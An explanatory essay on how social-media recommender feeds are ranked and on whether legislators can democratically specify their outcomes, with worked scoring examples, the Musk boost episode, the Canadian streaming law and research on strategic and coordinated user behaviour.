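# Democratic control of recommender systems: who sets the outcome and why regulators cannot simply specify it

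## How a feed is produced and who decides what it shows

A recommender system is software that selects items from a larger stock and orders them for each user. On social media and video platforms, the items are mostly posts and clips, and the ordered list is the user's feed. Billions of people use such systems every day. Similar software picks films on Netflix and products on Amazon, which introduced the first widely known large-scale version in the late 1990s. Social media companies mostly followed in the 2010s, having previously shown the newest posts first.

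Newest-first order works badly on a large platform. Chris Meserole's *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* (Brookings) explains that the number of posts grows much faster than anyone's free time, so newness becomes a poor guide to what a person would want to see, and accounts seeking an audience flood the feed to stay at the top. By early 2020, users were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) notes that Instagram users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds by 2016, before the company began to rank them. Some selection is hard to avoid, and chronological order is itself a selection that favours whoever posts most often.

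### From the stock to the feed

The large platforms build their feeds in much the same way. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the common design, based on company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. For example, suppose someone posts an angry complaint about a planned bus lane, and a neighbour who does not follow the account opens the app an hour later.

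Automated moderation filters first remove posts that break the platform's policies and flag doubtful ones to be ranked lower later. The complaint passes these filters. Next, a fast, rough step called candidate generation narrows what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit this user now. X (Twitter until 2023) describes two sources of candidates in the documentation for its feed software (X, 2026). The first is recent posts from accounts the user follows. The second is posts from all other accounts, which a model searches for close matches to the user's past likes, replies and shares. The neighbour has lately been replying to posts about parking, so the complaint comes from the second source.

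Then the system ranks the candidates. For each one, a model estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it, linger over it or hide it. Engineers train the model on past behaviour, so in effect it predicts the neighbour's reaction to the complaint from how similar people reacted to similar posts. Recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares is called engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines it more carefully as behaviour "thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders". The correlation is assumed because companies want satisfied users who come back but can't measure how showing one post at one moment affects those aims, whereas they can record a click or a swipe immediately for every item.

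The predictions are not very good, at least for individuals. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and that TikTok users engage with a little over 5%. The models do better in the aggregate. They are good at finding posts that will appeal to many people, and at matching a niche post with the few who care about it.

### A score worked by hand

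Ranking ends with one number per post. The usual formula multiplies each predicted chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + ("show less" weight × chance of a "show less")

The weight for "show less" is negative because a user who presses that button is rejecting the post. In an example with invented numbers, a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 4 and a "show less" has a weight of −10, and three posts compete for the top of the neighbour's feed.

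| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of "show less" | Score, reply weight 4 | Score, reply weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Local newspaper's report | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Stranger's bus-lane complaint | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The complaint scores 0.08 + (4 × 0.10) − (10 × 0.03) = 0.18 and comes last. Doubling the reply weight to 8 raises its score to 0.58 and puts it first. It overtakes the newspaper once the weight passes 4.625, and the photo once it passes 5.25. The predictions stay the same, including that the neighbour is three times as likely to ask for less of the complaint as of the photo. The order changes only because of the reply weight, which someone at the company chose.

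Real formulas have many more terms. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated walk-through of X's 2026 code, counts about sixty predictions, with weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report to the moderators. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a given viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. A claim based on these weights, that one report cancels 468 likes, is therefore wrong. Reports are so rare that their predicted chance needs a huge weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report subtracts about 0.023 from the score, and a 5% chance of a like adds 0.025.

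A higher score also does not bring a proportionate rise in exposure, meaning how often a post appears and to whom. In 2023 Twitter was multiplying the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned in *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (2023) that their reach could grow by less or more than that, depending on the user and the post. The table shows why. Doubling the reply weight roughly triples the complaint's score, but the neighbour only notices it move from third place to first.

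Because the model scores each post on its own, one author or topic can fill the top of the list. X therefore cuts the score of an author's second post to 62.5% of its value and the third to 43.75%, with a floor of 25% for later posts. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which would bring the complaint down from 0.58 to 0.435, still ahead of the photo. A last filter drops spam, gore and deleted posts, but skips 26 of its checks for authors the user follows. X picks 50 posts to show 35, so it has spares to replace those the filter drops.

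People chose the weights, discounts and filters in X's system, although X writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and uses the model to infer relevance from users' histories. These settings and the signals that go into the model make up the ranking rule, the part of the process that a platform sets directly.

### Posts that spread through follows and posts from strangers

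On early social networks, a post went only to its author's followers. Facebook and Twitter then added resharing, which let followers pass a post on to their own followers. Narayanan calls this the network model, and Twitter relied on it almost entirely until 2016. In the algorithmic model, the platform shows a post to the users it predicts will react, whether or not a chain of follows connects them to the author. TikTok's "For You" page is the best-known example. Nearly every platform now mixes these methods, and even a feed made up only of followed accounts is usually ranked.

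Feeds now include more posts from accounts the user has not friended or followed. Meserole cites Mark Zuckerberg's forecast that such accounts would supply more than 30% of the items in Facebook and Instagram feeds by 2023. On X, they supply about half of the candidate posts, according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and former industry staff.

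The change affects creators greatly. In a follow network, a creator can build an audience that will be there for the next post. Under pure recommendation, the number of followers stops mattering, the algorithm selects an audience for each post separately, and a change in the ranking rule can wipe out a creator's reach at any time. Narayanan cites a 2022 study in which the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos drew 76% of its views, and the most-watched video had on average 64 times the views of the median one. On YouTube, which relies more on subscriptions, the figures were 73% and 40 times. These results fit his view that attention becomes more concentrated on a few videos as the algorithm's role grows, though two platforms are thin evidence.

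Follow networks were unequal too. The philosopher Étienne Brown, in *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026), cites a study of Twitter in which the top 20% of users held more than 96% of all followers and received 93% of retweets. Recommendation can also help people who can't easily find what they want by following accounts. Narayanan gives the example of restaurants in Princeton, a town too small to support its own food account. A recommender can collect occasional clips about them from accounts that mostly post about other things.

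### Who sets the ranking rule

Hardly anyone inside a company decides what the feed should be like. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley who has worked on several of these studies, described the process at a 2022 conference in Toronto. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Building democracy into recommender systems will require new tools and frameworks*, he said that optimisation at a large platform looks "more like a complicated negotiation between multiple teams who monitor different metrics" than one algorithm pursuing one target. Platforms try out thousands of changes a year, usually through A/B tests, in which the company gives the changed version to a random sample of users and compares their behaviour with that of a group kept on the old version.

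Stray and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, describe a team at an imaginary news service that wants its feed to include more political viewpoints. The team must choose a measure of diversity, collect human ratings, train a model on them, build the model's output into the ranking and run A/B tests. If engagement falls, the team must persuade colleagues responsible for engagement that the added diversity is worth the loss. If it succeeds, it sets "guardrails", numerical limits on how far anyone's later changes may reduce diversity. The example is a composite drawn from experience.

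Engagement has the advantage in these negotiations. Companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, Moehring and colleagues write, and investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers. Facebook ran into this conflict in early 2021. It surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world", trained a model on the answers and used it to push such posts down. The first version reduced these posts, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one. Narayanan, who recounts the episode, points out that Facebook let users define "bad". The company still decided how much usage to give up to reduce such posts.

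A separate recommender usually picks the ads. Advertisers influence the rest of the feed mostly through the platform's business model, so they rarely need to ask for anything. On a platform funded by advertising, users who stay longer see more ads, and their behaviour supplies the data for targeting the next ones. Advertising can also affect the order of posts more directly. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's software can reorder ordinary posts after ranking so that ads appear only beside "brand-safe" ones. Anyone with the money can also buy reach through promoted posts or a subscription. Brown counts this among the inequalities that give some citizens more political influence than others.

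Owners can skip the negotiation. In February 2023 Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the year before, posted about the Super Bowl and drew about 9.1 million views, while a post by President Biden on the same game drew nearly 29 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* (2023), which relies on internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the events, Musk's deputies told engineers that they would lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it. By Monday afternoon the software was multiplying the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempting them from the filters that stop a single account from flooding the feed. By one internal estimate, over 90% of his followers were seeing his posts. After an uproar among users, the company reduced the multiplier but did not remove it.

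Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee (Fortune, 2023). However, figures that a Queensland University of Technology researcher collected through Twitter's own data interface fit Platformer's account, according to *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023).

The episode also shows how much users influence a feed. Engineers suggested that Musk's numbers were poor partly because so many people had blocked or muted him. Another engineer had told him the week before that public interest in him was declining, and Musk fired that engineer. Users had been reducing his exposure without any decision by the company, and the company had to override its ordinary ranking rule to cancel their effect.

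Users' behaviour also trains the models that rank later posts, and creators watch closely for what increases their reach. Some ask followers for likes or messages because they believe the software rewards them; others post in bulk and hope that something spreads widely. When Facebook reweighted its feed in 2018 to favour exchanges between friends and family, divisive content gained reach instead. Narayanan therefore rejects the choice between "people on Twitter are too negative" and "the algorithm rewards negativity", since each reinforces the other.

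Stray remarked in Toronto that all recommender systems are in some sense voting systems. If so, they differ from ordinary elections, because most voters do not know that a reply may count for ten times as much as a like, and the company can change these weights between one visit and the next. A legislature could prescribe some of the weights instead. But the outcome, meaning what results once users and creators have acted under the ranking rule, would still depend on millions of people whom the law does not direct, so it is unclear whether a society can democratically choose what its recommender systems bring about.

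## What it means to specify an outcome

Legislators who want to change a feed could specify an input by law, for example by forbidding platforms to use health data, or part of the ranking rule, such as the weight on replies. They could also try to specify exposure, behaviour, an effect on individuals or an effect on society. Only the last four are outcomes, because the platform settles its inputs and ranking rule before anyone opens the app.

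| What the law fixes | Example | Whose actions decide whether the requirement holds |
|---|---|---|
| Input | No use of health data | The platform's |
| Ranking rule | A reply counts for at most twice as much as a like | The platform's |
| Exposure | Local news gets 30% of views | The platform's, those of local reporters, and those of users who scroll far enough |
| Behaviour | Teenagers average no more than an hour a day | Mostly the teenagers' |
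| Effect on individuals | Users sleep as well as non-users | The users', their families' and their employers' |
| Effect on society | Supporters of rival parties grow less hostile | Nearly everyone's, including people who never use the platform |

### Infinite scroll, local news and party hostility

Real proposals often involve more than one of these levels. One example is a ban on infinite scroll, the design in which a feed loads more posts whenever the user nears the bottom. A platform can comply fully in one software update by ending each page after 20 posts and adding a "more" button, and an official can check by opening the app. Infinite scroll is part of the interface, not the ranking, but the platform sets both directly. Supporters of the ban presumably care about hours of use or lost sleep, and a user can still press "more" until three in the morning, so the platform could obey the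 law without the law achieving its purpose.

"30% local news" could refer to several quantities, though it sounds just as definite. Suppose 30 of every 100 posts that users scroll past are local news, and that users spend 2 seconds on each of them and 10 seconds on each of the others. Local news then has 30% of the views but only 60 of 760 seconds, or 8% of viewing time. To raise its share of viewing time to 30%, the platform would have to make about 68 of every 100 posts local news, assuming that users keep the same habits and don't leave. The law would also have to say whether the share applies to each user or to the platform as a whole, because a platform could meet an overall 30% by showing three users in ten only local news and the rest none. Either target also depends on enough local news being reported.

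The gap between views and viewing time reflects a limit on what recommenders control. Leerssen (2020), in *The Soap Box as a Black Box*, points out that they determine exposure but not access, since users can still reach a post through search or a direct link. The philosopher Seth Lazar writes, in the Knight Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, that platforms distribute only potential attention, because people can ignore a post they are shown.

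"Less hostility between parties" is an effect on society, and no platform has a setting for it. Legislators could instead specify something easier to enforce, such as fewer insulting replies (behaviour) or fewer views of insulting posts (exposure). But either could improve while the hostility remained, for instance if the angriest users moved to another app. Legislators would also have to decide whose hostility counts. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025) distinguishes the complaint that platforms damage the beliefs of the general public from the complaint that they radicalise a few people at the ideological margin. A ranking rule could make the typical voter slightly less hostile and still push a few hundred people towards violence, which a population average would not show.

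### The outcome as a function of the rule

A little notation helps to show why the levels differ. Let y be the outcome, r the ranking rule (including interface settings such as infinite scroll), u what users do and c what creators make. Then

y = F(r, u, c)

where F stands for everything that turns these three into a result. If users and creators behaved the same way under every rule, regulators could study F once and pick the r they liked. But their behaviour depends on the rule, so the formula becomes

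y = F(r, u(r), c(r)).

A change in r therefore alters y directly, through users and through creators. The three effects need not point the same way.

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe the recommender, its viewers and its creators as a coupled dynamical system, meaning that each has an internal state that the others' actions keep changing. They give a simplified example of a viewer who gets bored:

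next attention span = 0.5 × current attention span + video quality

watch time = video quality × current attention span

"Quality" here means roughly how appealing the video is. If it stays at 2, attention span settles at 4, because half of 4, plus 2, is 4. Watch time then settles at 2 × 4 = 8. Now suppose a regulator wants to halve watch time to 4 and has the platform cut appeal from 2 to 1. In the first period watch time is 1 × 4 = 4, which meets the target. But the viewer's attention span then shrinks to 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and watch time shrinks with it until both settle at 2. The regulator has cut viewing by three quarters instead of half. An appeal of about 1.41 would eventually have brought watch time to 4, but watch time in the first period would have been about 5.7, and the regulator might have abandoned the change as a failure.

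An outcome is reachable if at least one permissible ranking rule would produce it after users and creators have responded. In symbols, y* is reachable if F(r, u(r), c(r)) = y* for some r in R, the set of rules that engineers can build and the law allows. For the bored viewer, watch time settles at twice the square of the appeal. If no platform can raise appeal above 3, no rule can keep watch time above 18, even if a legislature sets a higher target. Two goals may also be impossible to reach together even though each is reachable alone. For example, one rule might give local news 30% of viewing time and another might keep every current user, but no rule might do both.

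The same rule may also lead to different results depending on a platform's history. Leerssen calls the interaction between users and algorithm "recursive and unpredictable" and mentions path dependence. For example, a rule that would have kept a platform civil early on may do little once its civil users have left.

### Input and output regulation

Even before social media, regulators could choose to regulate what goes into a decision or what comes out of it. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report on a workshop of computer scientists, economists and lawyers, calls these approaches "input" and "output" regulation. Its example of output regulation is the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines. If an employer accepts 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below four-fifths and so counts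 as evidence of adverse impact. Supporters of input regulation argue that officials can monitor inputs more easily than outputs.

An employer can correct its acceptance rates because it decides whom to accept, even though it doesn't decide who applies. A platform has similar control over exposure, but not over users' sleep or hostility between parties. Rules about which inputs a platform may use have a different weakness. A platform barred from using a person's age can often infer it from what the person watches, and even a platform that neither uses nor infers age may still produce the result that worried the legislators.

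Under output regulation, the platform chooses r, as long as y meets the requirement. The law forbids every rule that would miss the target, without naming any of them. Canadians have argued over whether this leaves platforms free. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 requires services to recommend Canadian programming and to ensure that their controls over programming produce "results allowing its discovery" (quoted in Karadeglija, 2026). While the act was still a bill, Ian Scott, chair of the CRTC, the country's broadcasting regulator, told senators that he did not want to manipulate the platforms' algorithms himself. He told the industry, "I want you to manipulate it to produce a particular outcome." Geist (2022), a critic of the bill, took this to confirm that the law would require algorithmic manipulation after all.

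When Scott returned that November to explain himself, he said that the bill did not let the regulator prescribe algorithms or source code, and that platforms could promote Canadian work through advertising, curated lists or promotional reels (Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications, *Evidence*, 2022). This leaves platforms a real choice as long as those methods are enough to meet the target. If they aren't, the platform has to change its ranking or miss the target, and Geist's objection becomes hard to answer.

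The hearing also shows how easily people shift from one level to another. Senator Julie Miville-Dechêne asked what would happen if a platform missed its results for French-language music, and remarked that Spotify's users listen to very little of it. Her remark was about behaviour, although a law about discovery concerns exposure. Scott first described the outcome as Canadians finding Canadian content, but moments later he said, "The desired outcome is to show us how you will encourage discoverability", which describes a plan rather than an outcome.

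### The argument against guaranteed outcomes

The case that regulators cannot simply specify what a recommender brings about rests on five premises:

1. The ranking rule, users and creators produce outcomes jointly.
2. Users respond to the rule.
3. Creators respond to it too.
4. Regulators cannot predict or measure these responses well enough to tell which rule would give the chosen outcome, or who caused a miss.
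5. A free society may not dictate what users read and what creators make.

Therefore the law can govern the ranking rule and the procedure by which platforms set it, but it cannot guarantee the outcome.

Leerssen supports the first premise by arguing that users "co-determine" recommendations, because they upload the posts and their behaviour trains the models, so the operator does not have full control. This is plainly right about behaviour and effects on people, but less decisive about exposure, because a platform could ignore its users' signals and fill every feed by hand. A ceiling on exposure is easier still to meet, since a platform can bring views of a topic it can recognise close to zero without users' help. But it can't guarantee a minimum number of views for something that few people make or want to see.

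The second and third premises are matters of degree. If users and creators responded only slightly to a rule change, regulators could treat u and c as nearly fixed without losing much.

*The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Krauth, 2022), a dissertation, supports the fourth premise with four reasons why the effects of recommendation are hard to work out. First, experiments are expensive and mostly need a platform's cooperation, and researchers can observe things such as happiness only through proxies such as clicks. Second, recommendations change the behaviour that produces the next recommendations, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Third, large platforms combine several algorithms in a chain that is harder to analyse than its parts. Fourth, exposure often brings money, so creators adapt to the ranking in ways that look erratic to anyone who ignores their incentives. These problems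 affect a company's own researchers as well as outsiders.

But the fourth premise combines two claims that matter for different purposes. Regulators need to know that a platform caused a bad result if they want to fine it, but if they only want a better result next year, they need to know which change would help and don't have to decide who is to blame.

The fifth premise is moral and legal, and it covers only lawful speech and reading, since every state forbids some content. It rules out commands to users and creators, but it can't rule out every influence on them, because any ranking rule influences them, including the one a company picks when no law applies.

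On this argument, the law can specify only the rule and the procedure. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) suggests that procedure can include rules that people know in advance, the same treatment for similar cases, and a way to challenge decisions.

### Influence without a guarantee

The conclusion follows from the premises, but a guarantee is a high standard. Legislators set speed limits to reduce road deaths, even though the limits don't guarantee any particular number of deaths, because drivers decide how to drive. Anyone who concludes that the law should not aim at an outcome because it cannot guarantee one must also assume that permissible rules affect the outcome too weakly or too erratically for anyone to steer it. That assumption is empirical, and it could be false for exposure to local news and true for party hostility.

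In a Knight Institute essay, Lazar grants that platforms "do not unilaterally decide what we will attend to", but argues that their designs make some ways of communicating easy and others hard. The platforms' record supports this. They cannot order anyone to click, and they face the same unpredictable users and creators as a regulator would, yet they still pursue engagement through thousands of trial changes a year. Some changes go wrong, as Facebook's reweighting did in 2018, but the company could see what had happened and try something else. If the first four premises made steering impossible, the companies could not steer either.

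Hitting a target can require little knowledge, as the bored viewer example shows. Suppose the regulator wants a watch time of 4 and has never seen the equations, but waits for watch time to settle after each change in the videos' appeal. An appeal of 2 gives 8, which is too high, and an appeal of 1 gives 2, which is too low. Trying 1.5 gives 4.5, and 1.4 gives 3.92, which is within 2% of the target. The regulator didn't need a model of the viewer, only patience, a reliable measure of watch time, and the knowledge that less appealing videos lead to less watching. But the viewer's habits also had to stay the same throughout the search, which is less likely on a real platform.

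Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems as they change. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) apply it to fairness between users and between creators. They warn that a correction made at a single point in time may fail, because the feedback that caused the disparity continues and can bring it back. They propose that the recommender pursue fairness over a longer period, balanced against engagement, instead of enforcing it at every step. They treat the platform, not a public agency, as the controller. Still, if they are right, a legislature that writes a fixed correction into a statute and never updates it is using a poor method, even if its goal is good.

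### The comparison with inflation targets

A government that sets an inflation target chooses an outcome that it cannot command. In the United Kingdom, elected ministers set the target, which has been a 2% annual rise in consumer prices since 2003. The actual rate depends on the decisions of millions of firms, workers and shoppers, and the Bank of England doesn't tell any of them what to charge or pay. Its committee changes an interest rate, watches what happens and changes it again. When inflation is more than one percentage point from the target, the governor must write a public letter explaining why and what the Bank will do about it.

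Setting a target does not guarantee the outcome. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, ten months after the committee began raising its rate. The committee raised the rate from 0.1% in December 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023, and inflation was back at 2% in May 2024. Economists still argue about how much of the fall the Bank caused and how much came from cheaper energy.

All five premises have counterparts here. Many people produce the outcome jointly, households and firms respond to policy, the Bank predicted badly, nobody can divide the credit or blame exactly, and the state leaves most prices alone. Yet an elected government chooses the target and an agency pursues it. So the premises do not by themselves show that a society can't choose an outcome for its recommender systems. They are reasons not to treat a missed target as proof of an offence. The Bank's public letter is one alternative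 to a fine.

The comparison is also weaker because inflation has an agreed index and party hostility does not. People disagree about what belongs in the basket of goods, but governments and businesses accept the published figure and write it into pensions and contracts. The share of views going to local news could have a similarly accepted index once someone had settled what counts as local news.

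The Bank also has one main instrument, the interest rate, and economists broadly agree that raising it tends to lower inflation. A ranking rule has dozens of weights. Raising the weight on a kind of post normally means that more people see it, but it may not be clear whether that increases or reduces hostility. A regulator who gets a bad result and doesn't know whether the last change helped or hurt can't tell which way to adjust the weights next, so the search that worked for the bored viewer no longer works.

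A regulator also would not control the instrument directly. The Bank sets its own interest rate, but the weights are set by the platform, which usually profits from engagement. Canada's arrangement comes closest to the Bank's method of repeated correction. Scott told the senators that if a platform reported a missed objective, the regulator would ask how it now planned to meet it. He compared this to how the regulator might change the split of money between separate French and English music funds if one side was doing badly. The method has no results to judge yet. In August 2026 the regulator was still finalising the dates of proceedings that would decide what streaming services must do, according to Karadeglija's *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (2026), and the United States had pressed Canada to change its position.

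Publishing the target may also have a different effect. Firms set prices partly by what they expect inflation to be, so a credible 2% target helps bring about 2% inflation. By contrast, creators who learn that a platform must show more "local news" have a reason to label whatever they already make as local news. The CCC workshop advised asking, for any proposed metric, who it affects and how they might respond.

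Finally, a ranking rule affects the people who choose the target. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* warns that such systems can shape people so deeply that trying to identify what a democracy wants becomes incoherent, or at least open to subversion. It still allows that careful regulation is possible, and schools and broadcasters have always influenced the voters who decide how to run them. But while an interest rate doesn't select which articles about inflation people read, a ranking rule helps select what they read about platforms, parties and one another, and some of them will want a different target next year because of it.

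## How users change the result

Suppose a law made X halve the weight on replies to try to keep quarrels out of people's feeds. The neighbour who has been arguing about parking could start liking the angry posts she used to answer, so that the system keeps supplying them. She could also follow the people who write them, whose posts would then reach her by another route, or take the argument to a different app. If the law only made X offer a "calmer feed" setting, she could leave it off, and her feed would stay as it was.

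Users behave strategically when they act to change what the recommender will do later, for example by pressing "like" on a quarrel to see more of them. But people also develop new tastes, follow new accounts or move to another app without thinking about the recommender. The difference matters to a regulator because strategic users may react as soon as they hear about a new rule, while new tastes and follows build up slowly and can outlast it.

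### Watching one thing to get more of another

A recommender normally treats a click as a sign that the user liked the item. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models what happens when users know this. In the model, the platform shows each new user a mix of videos, records which ones she watches, and then chooses the kind of video to show her from then on. The model assumes that the platform and the user want the same thing, so it leaves out conflicts over advertising or overuse.

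In a simplified example with invented numbers, a chess fan joins a platform where most people prefer football. Early on, it shows her a clip of a comedian whom nearly everyone enjoys, and she can only watch it or skip it. A chess feed later is worth 1 to her, and a football feed is worth 0. The future counts twice as much as the present, as in the main example by Haupt and colleagues.

| | Pleasure now | Chance of a chess feed later | Total value |
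|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the comedian | 1 | 30% | 1 + (2 × 0.3) = 1.6 |
| Skip the comedian | 0 | 90% | 0 + (2 × 0.9) = 1.8 |

So she skips a clip she would have enjoyed. She would watch it if she expected to delete the app soon and gave the future only as much weight as the present, because watching would then be worth 1.3 and skipping 0.9.

The platform infers so much from one clip because other chess fans skip it too. It takes their behaviour at face value, so it concludes that chess fans dislike the comedian and treats anyone who watches him as a football fan. This can be an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing behaviour alone. But Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two kinds of user, each member of a group that distorts its behaviour would do at least as well if the rest of the group stopped.

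In a fuller example, minority users skip everything mainstream, although they like most of it, and watch every video aimed at their group, including ones they don't enjoy. The majority has no reason to change its behaviour. The platform therefore ends up with an exaggerated picture of the minority's tastes. If people like the mainstream videos nearly as much as their favourites, a feed that showed everyone the same mainstream videos would serve them almost as well, and nobody would have to skip anything.

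One proposed remedy is a promise not to use reactions to widely liked videos for later recommendations. The chess fan could then watch the comedian without affecting her future feed. A regulator could write that promise into law as a restriction on inputs, and much of the benefit would come from users behaving differently, provided they believed the promise. Even if everyone clicked sincerely, the system would probably still misread minorities to some extent. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) shows in a later model that when both groups' tastes are measured with equal noise, the minority's share of content never exceeds its share of users and can fall well below it.

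### Do people really do this?

Haupt and colleagues surveyed TikTok users, and nearly 60% said they deliberately shape their feeds. One liked animal videos and comedy to get away from darker material. But the respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and they may think about algorithms more than most.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested users' behaviour as well as asking them about it. They built a music player that chose every song at random, recruited 750 people and analysed the results of 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and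 told the rest nothing about the algorithm.

People who heard about likes and dislikes gave 11.7 of them on average, while people who heard about listening time gave 6.4. Participants who heard nothing fell in between, about three away from either group. Average listening time did not change significantly. Hearing a different sentence or two about the algorithm led the first group to press the buttons about 80% more often than the second, with no change to the algorithm.

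The experiment also led half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half to think the researchers were studying the public's taste in music. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

Participants may simply have tried to be helpful. Cen and colleagues reply that people who heard about listening time also cut back on likes, which their instructions hadn't mentioned. That reply is not very strong, since anyone told that listening time matters more could infer that likes matter less. People expecting recommendations also did not respond more strongly to the information than people with nothing to gain, a result that the researchers call surprising and that weakens the case for strategy. The extra activity among those expecting recommendations is better evidence of strategy,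 because it appeared even when nobody had told them which actions counted.

Afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on their own platforms, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. ChatGPT sorted these answers in ten separate sessions, and the share in the first group had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so 47% is a rough estimate. Some people kept several accounts for different moods. Others browsed privately so that a passing interest wouldn't affect their later recommendations.

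If users respond to descriptions of an algorithm, publishing a ranking rule changes the behaviour that the rule will act on. This also makes it harder to tell whether a new rule works. Cen and colleagues point out that likes may rise because people dislike their new recommendations and are trying to correct them. A regulator could mistake those likes for approval.

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), the Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz write that users behave less strategically than creators do. This is a judgement in a research agenda, not a measurement, but it is plausible. A creator's income may depend on the ranking, while a user stands to gain only slightly better recommendations. Users also see too many items to plan a response to each. On the Chinese video app studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang,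 2026), a typical feed contains about 400 videos a day.

A few planned responses can make up a large share of a user's likes and replies when these are scarce. If someone watches 400 videos a day and reacts to 1% of them, the recommender gets four reactions, and one strategic like is a quarter of them. Watch time gives it far more data, most of which users probably produce without thinking. So surveys showing that about half of users sometimes strategise are compatible with most behaviour being sincere. Neither point establishes how much strategic users would change the outcome of a particular rule on a real platform.

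### When users act together

Users also click to change what other people see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 people and found that 32 had interacted with or avoided content for that reason. Some users organise campaigns. Readers on TikTok, for example, have urged one another to engage with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses these books.

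Such campaigns can work because recommenders infer one person's tastes from other people's behaviour, a method called collaborative filtering. The platform in effect fills in a grid, with a row for each user and a column for each item, using a few broad patterns found in the cells that already have data. It can miss a pattern that too few users produce.

For example, suppose 90 readers all like the same ten popular books, and nine others like only one obscure novel. Each like counts as a rating of 1. In this simple case, a pattern's strength (its singular value) is the square root of the number of readers times the number of books. That gives √900 = 30 for the popular books and √9 = 3 for the novel. If the platform can only detect patterns stronger than 4, it misses the novel's readers and offers them the popular books.

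Now 20 of the 90 agree to rate the novel 0.8, although they have no interest in it. The weaker pattern's strength rises to about 4.35, so the platform detects it and recommends the novel to the nine readers. It still recommends popular books to the 20, who rate them 1. If the 20 had rated the novel 0.6, the pattern would have stayed too weak to detect, and if they had rated it above 1, the platform would have started recommending it to them as well.

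Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign of this kind can improve some users' recommendations without worsening anyone's. It needs a minority whose tastes differ enough from the majority's, a platform that has learned too little about that minority, and enough majority users who settle on a suitable boost. Those majority users need to care only slightly about the minority. The platform also gains, even if the campaign is a protest against its algorithm, because its recommendations suit people better and the campaign adds engagement.

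Another experiment tested the idea on records from Goodreads, where readers list and review books. Researchers trained a small language model to recommend young-adult titles, then retrained it after adding invented interactions with ten little-known books and their authors. Recommendations for the readers of those books could improve a great deal, with little loss of overall accuracy. But the simulated campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, and a real campaign is unlikely to recruit close to that share.

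Fedorova and colleagues note that similar models could also describe harmful campaigns, such as those using bots or coordinated negative reviews. A law that gave likes more weight to help unknown authors would also give more influence to any group able to organise its likes.

### When a platform drops its ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 American election. The researchers gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed and compared them with users who kept the usual algorithmic feed. Those with the newest-first feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers found no detectable effect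 on polarisation or political attitudes.

A regulator who ordered the change to reduce incivility would have reduced people's exposure to it on Facebook, but would also have shown them more untrustworthy content. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a more selective experiment from the same election, which cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. Those users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of attitude changed, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

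In both experiments, the ranking rule affected exposure more than beliefs, at least within a few months. But neither experiment could show what would happen if the rule changed for everyone. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the newest-first study, which changed the feed for only some users, couldn't capture any effect ranking may have on attitudes by changing what people write.

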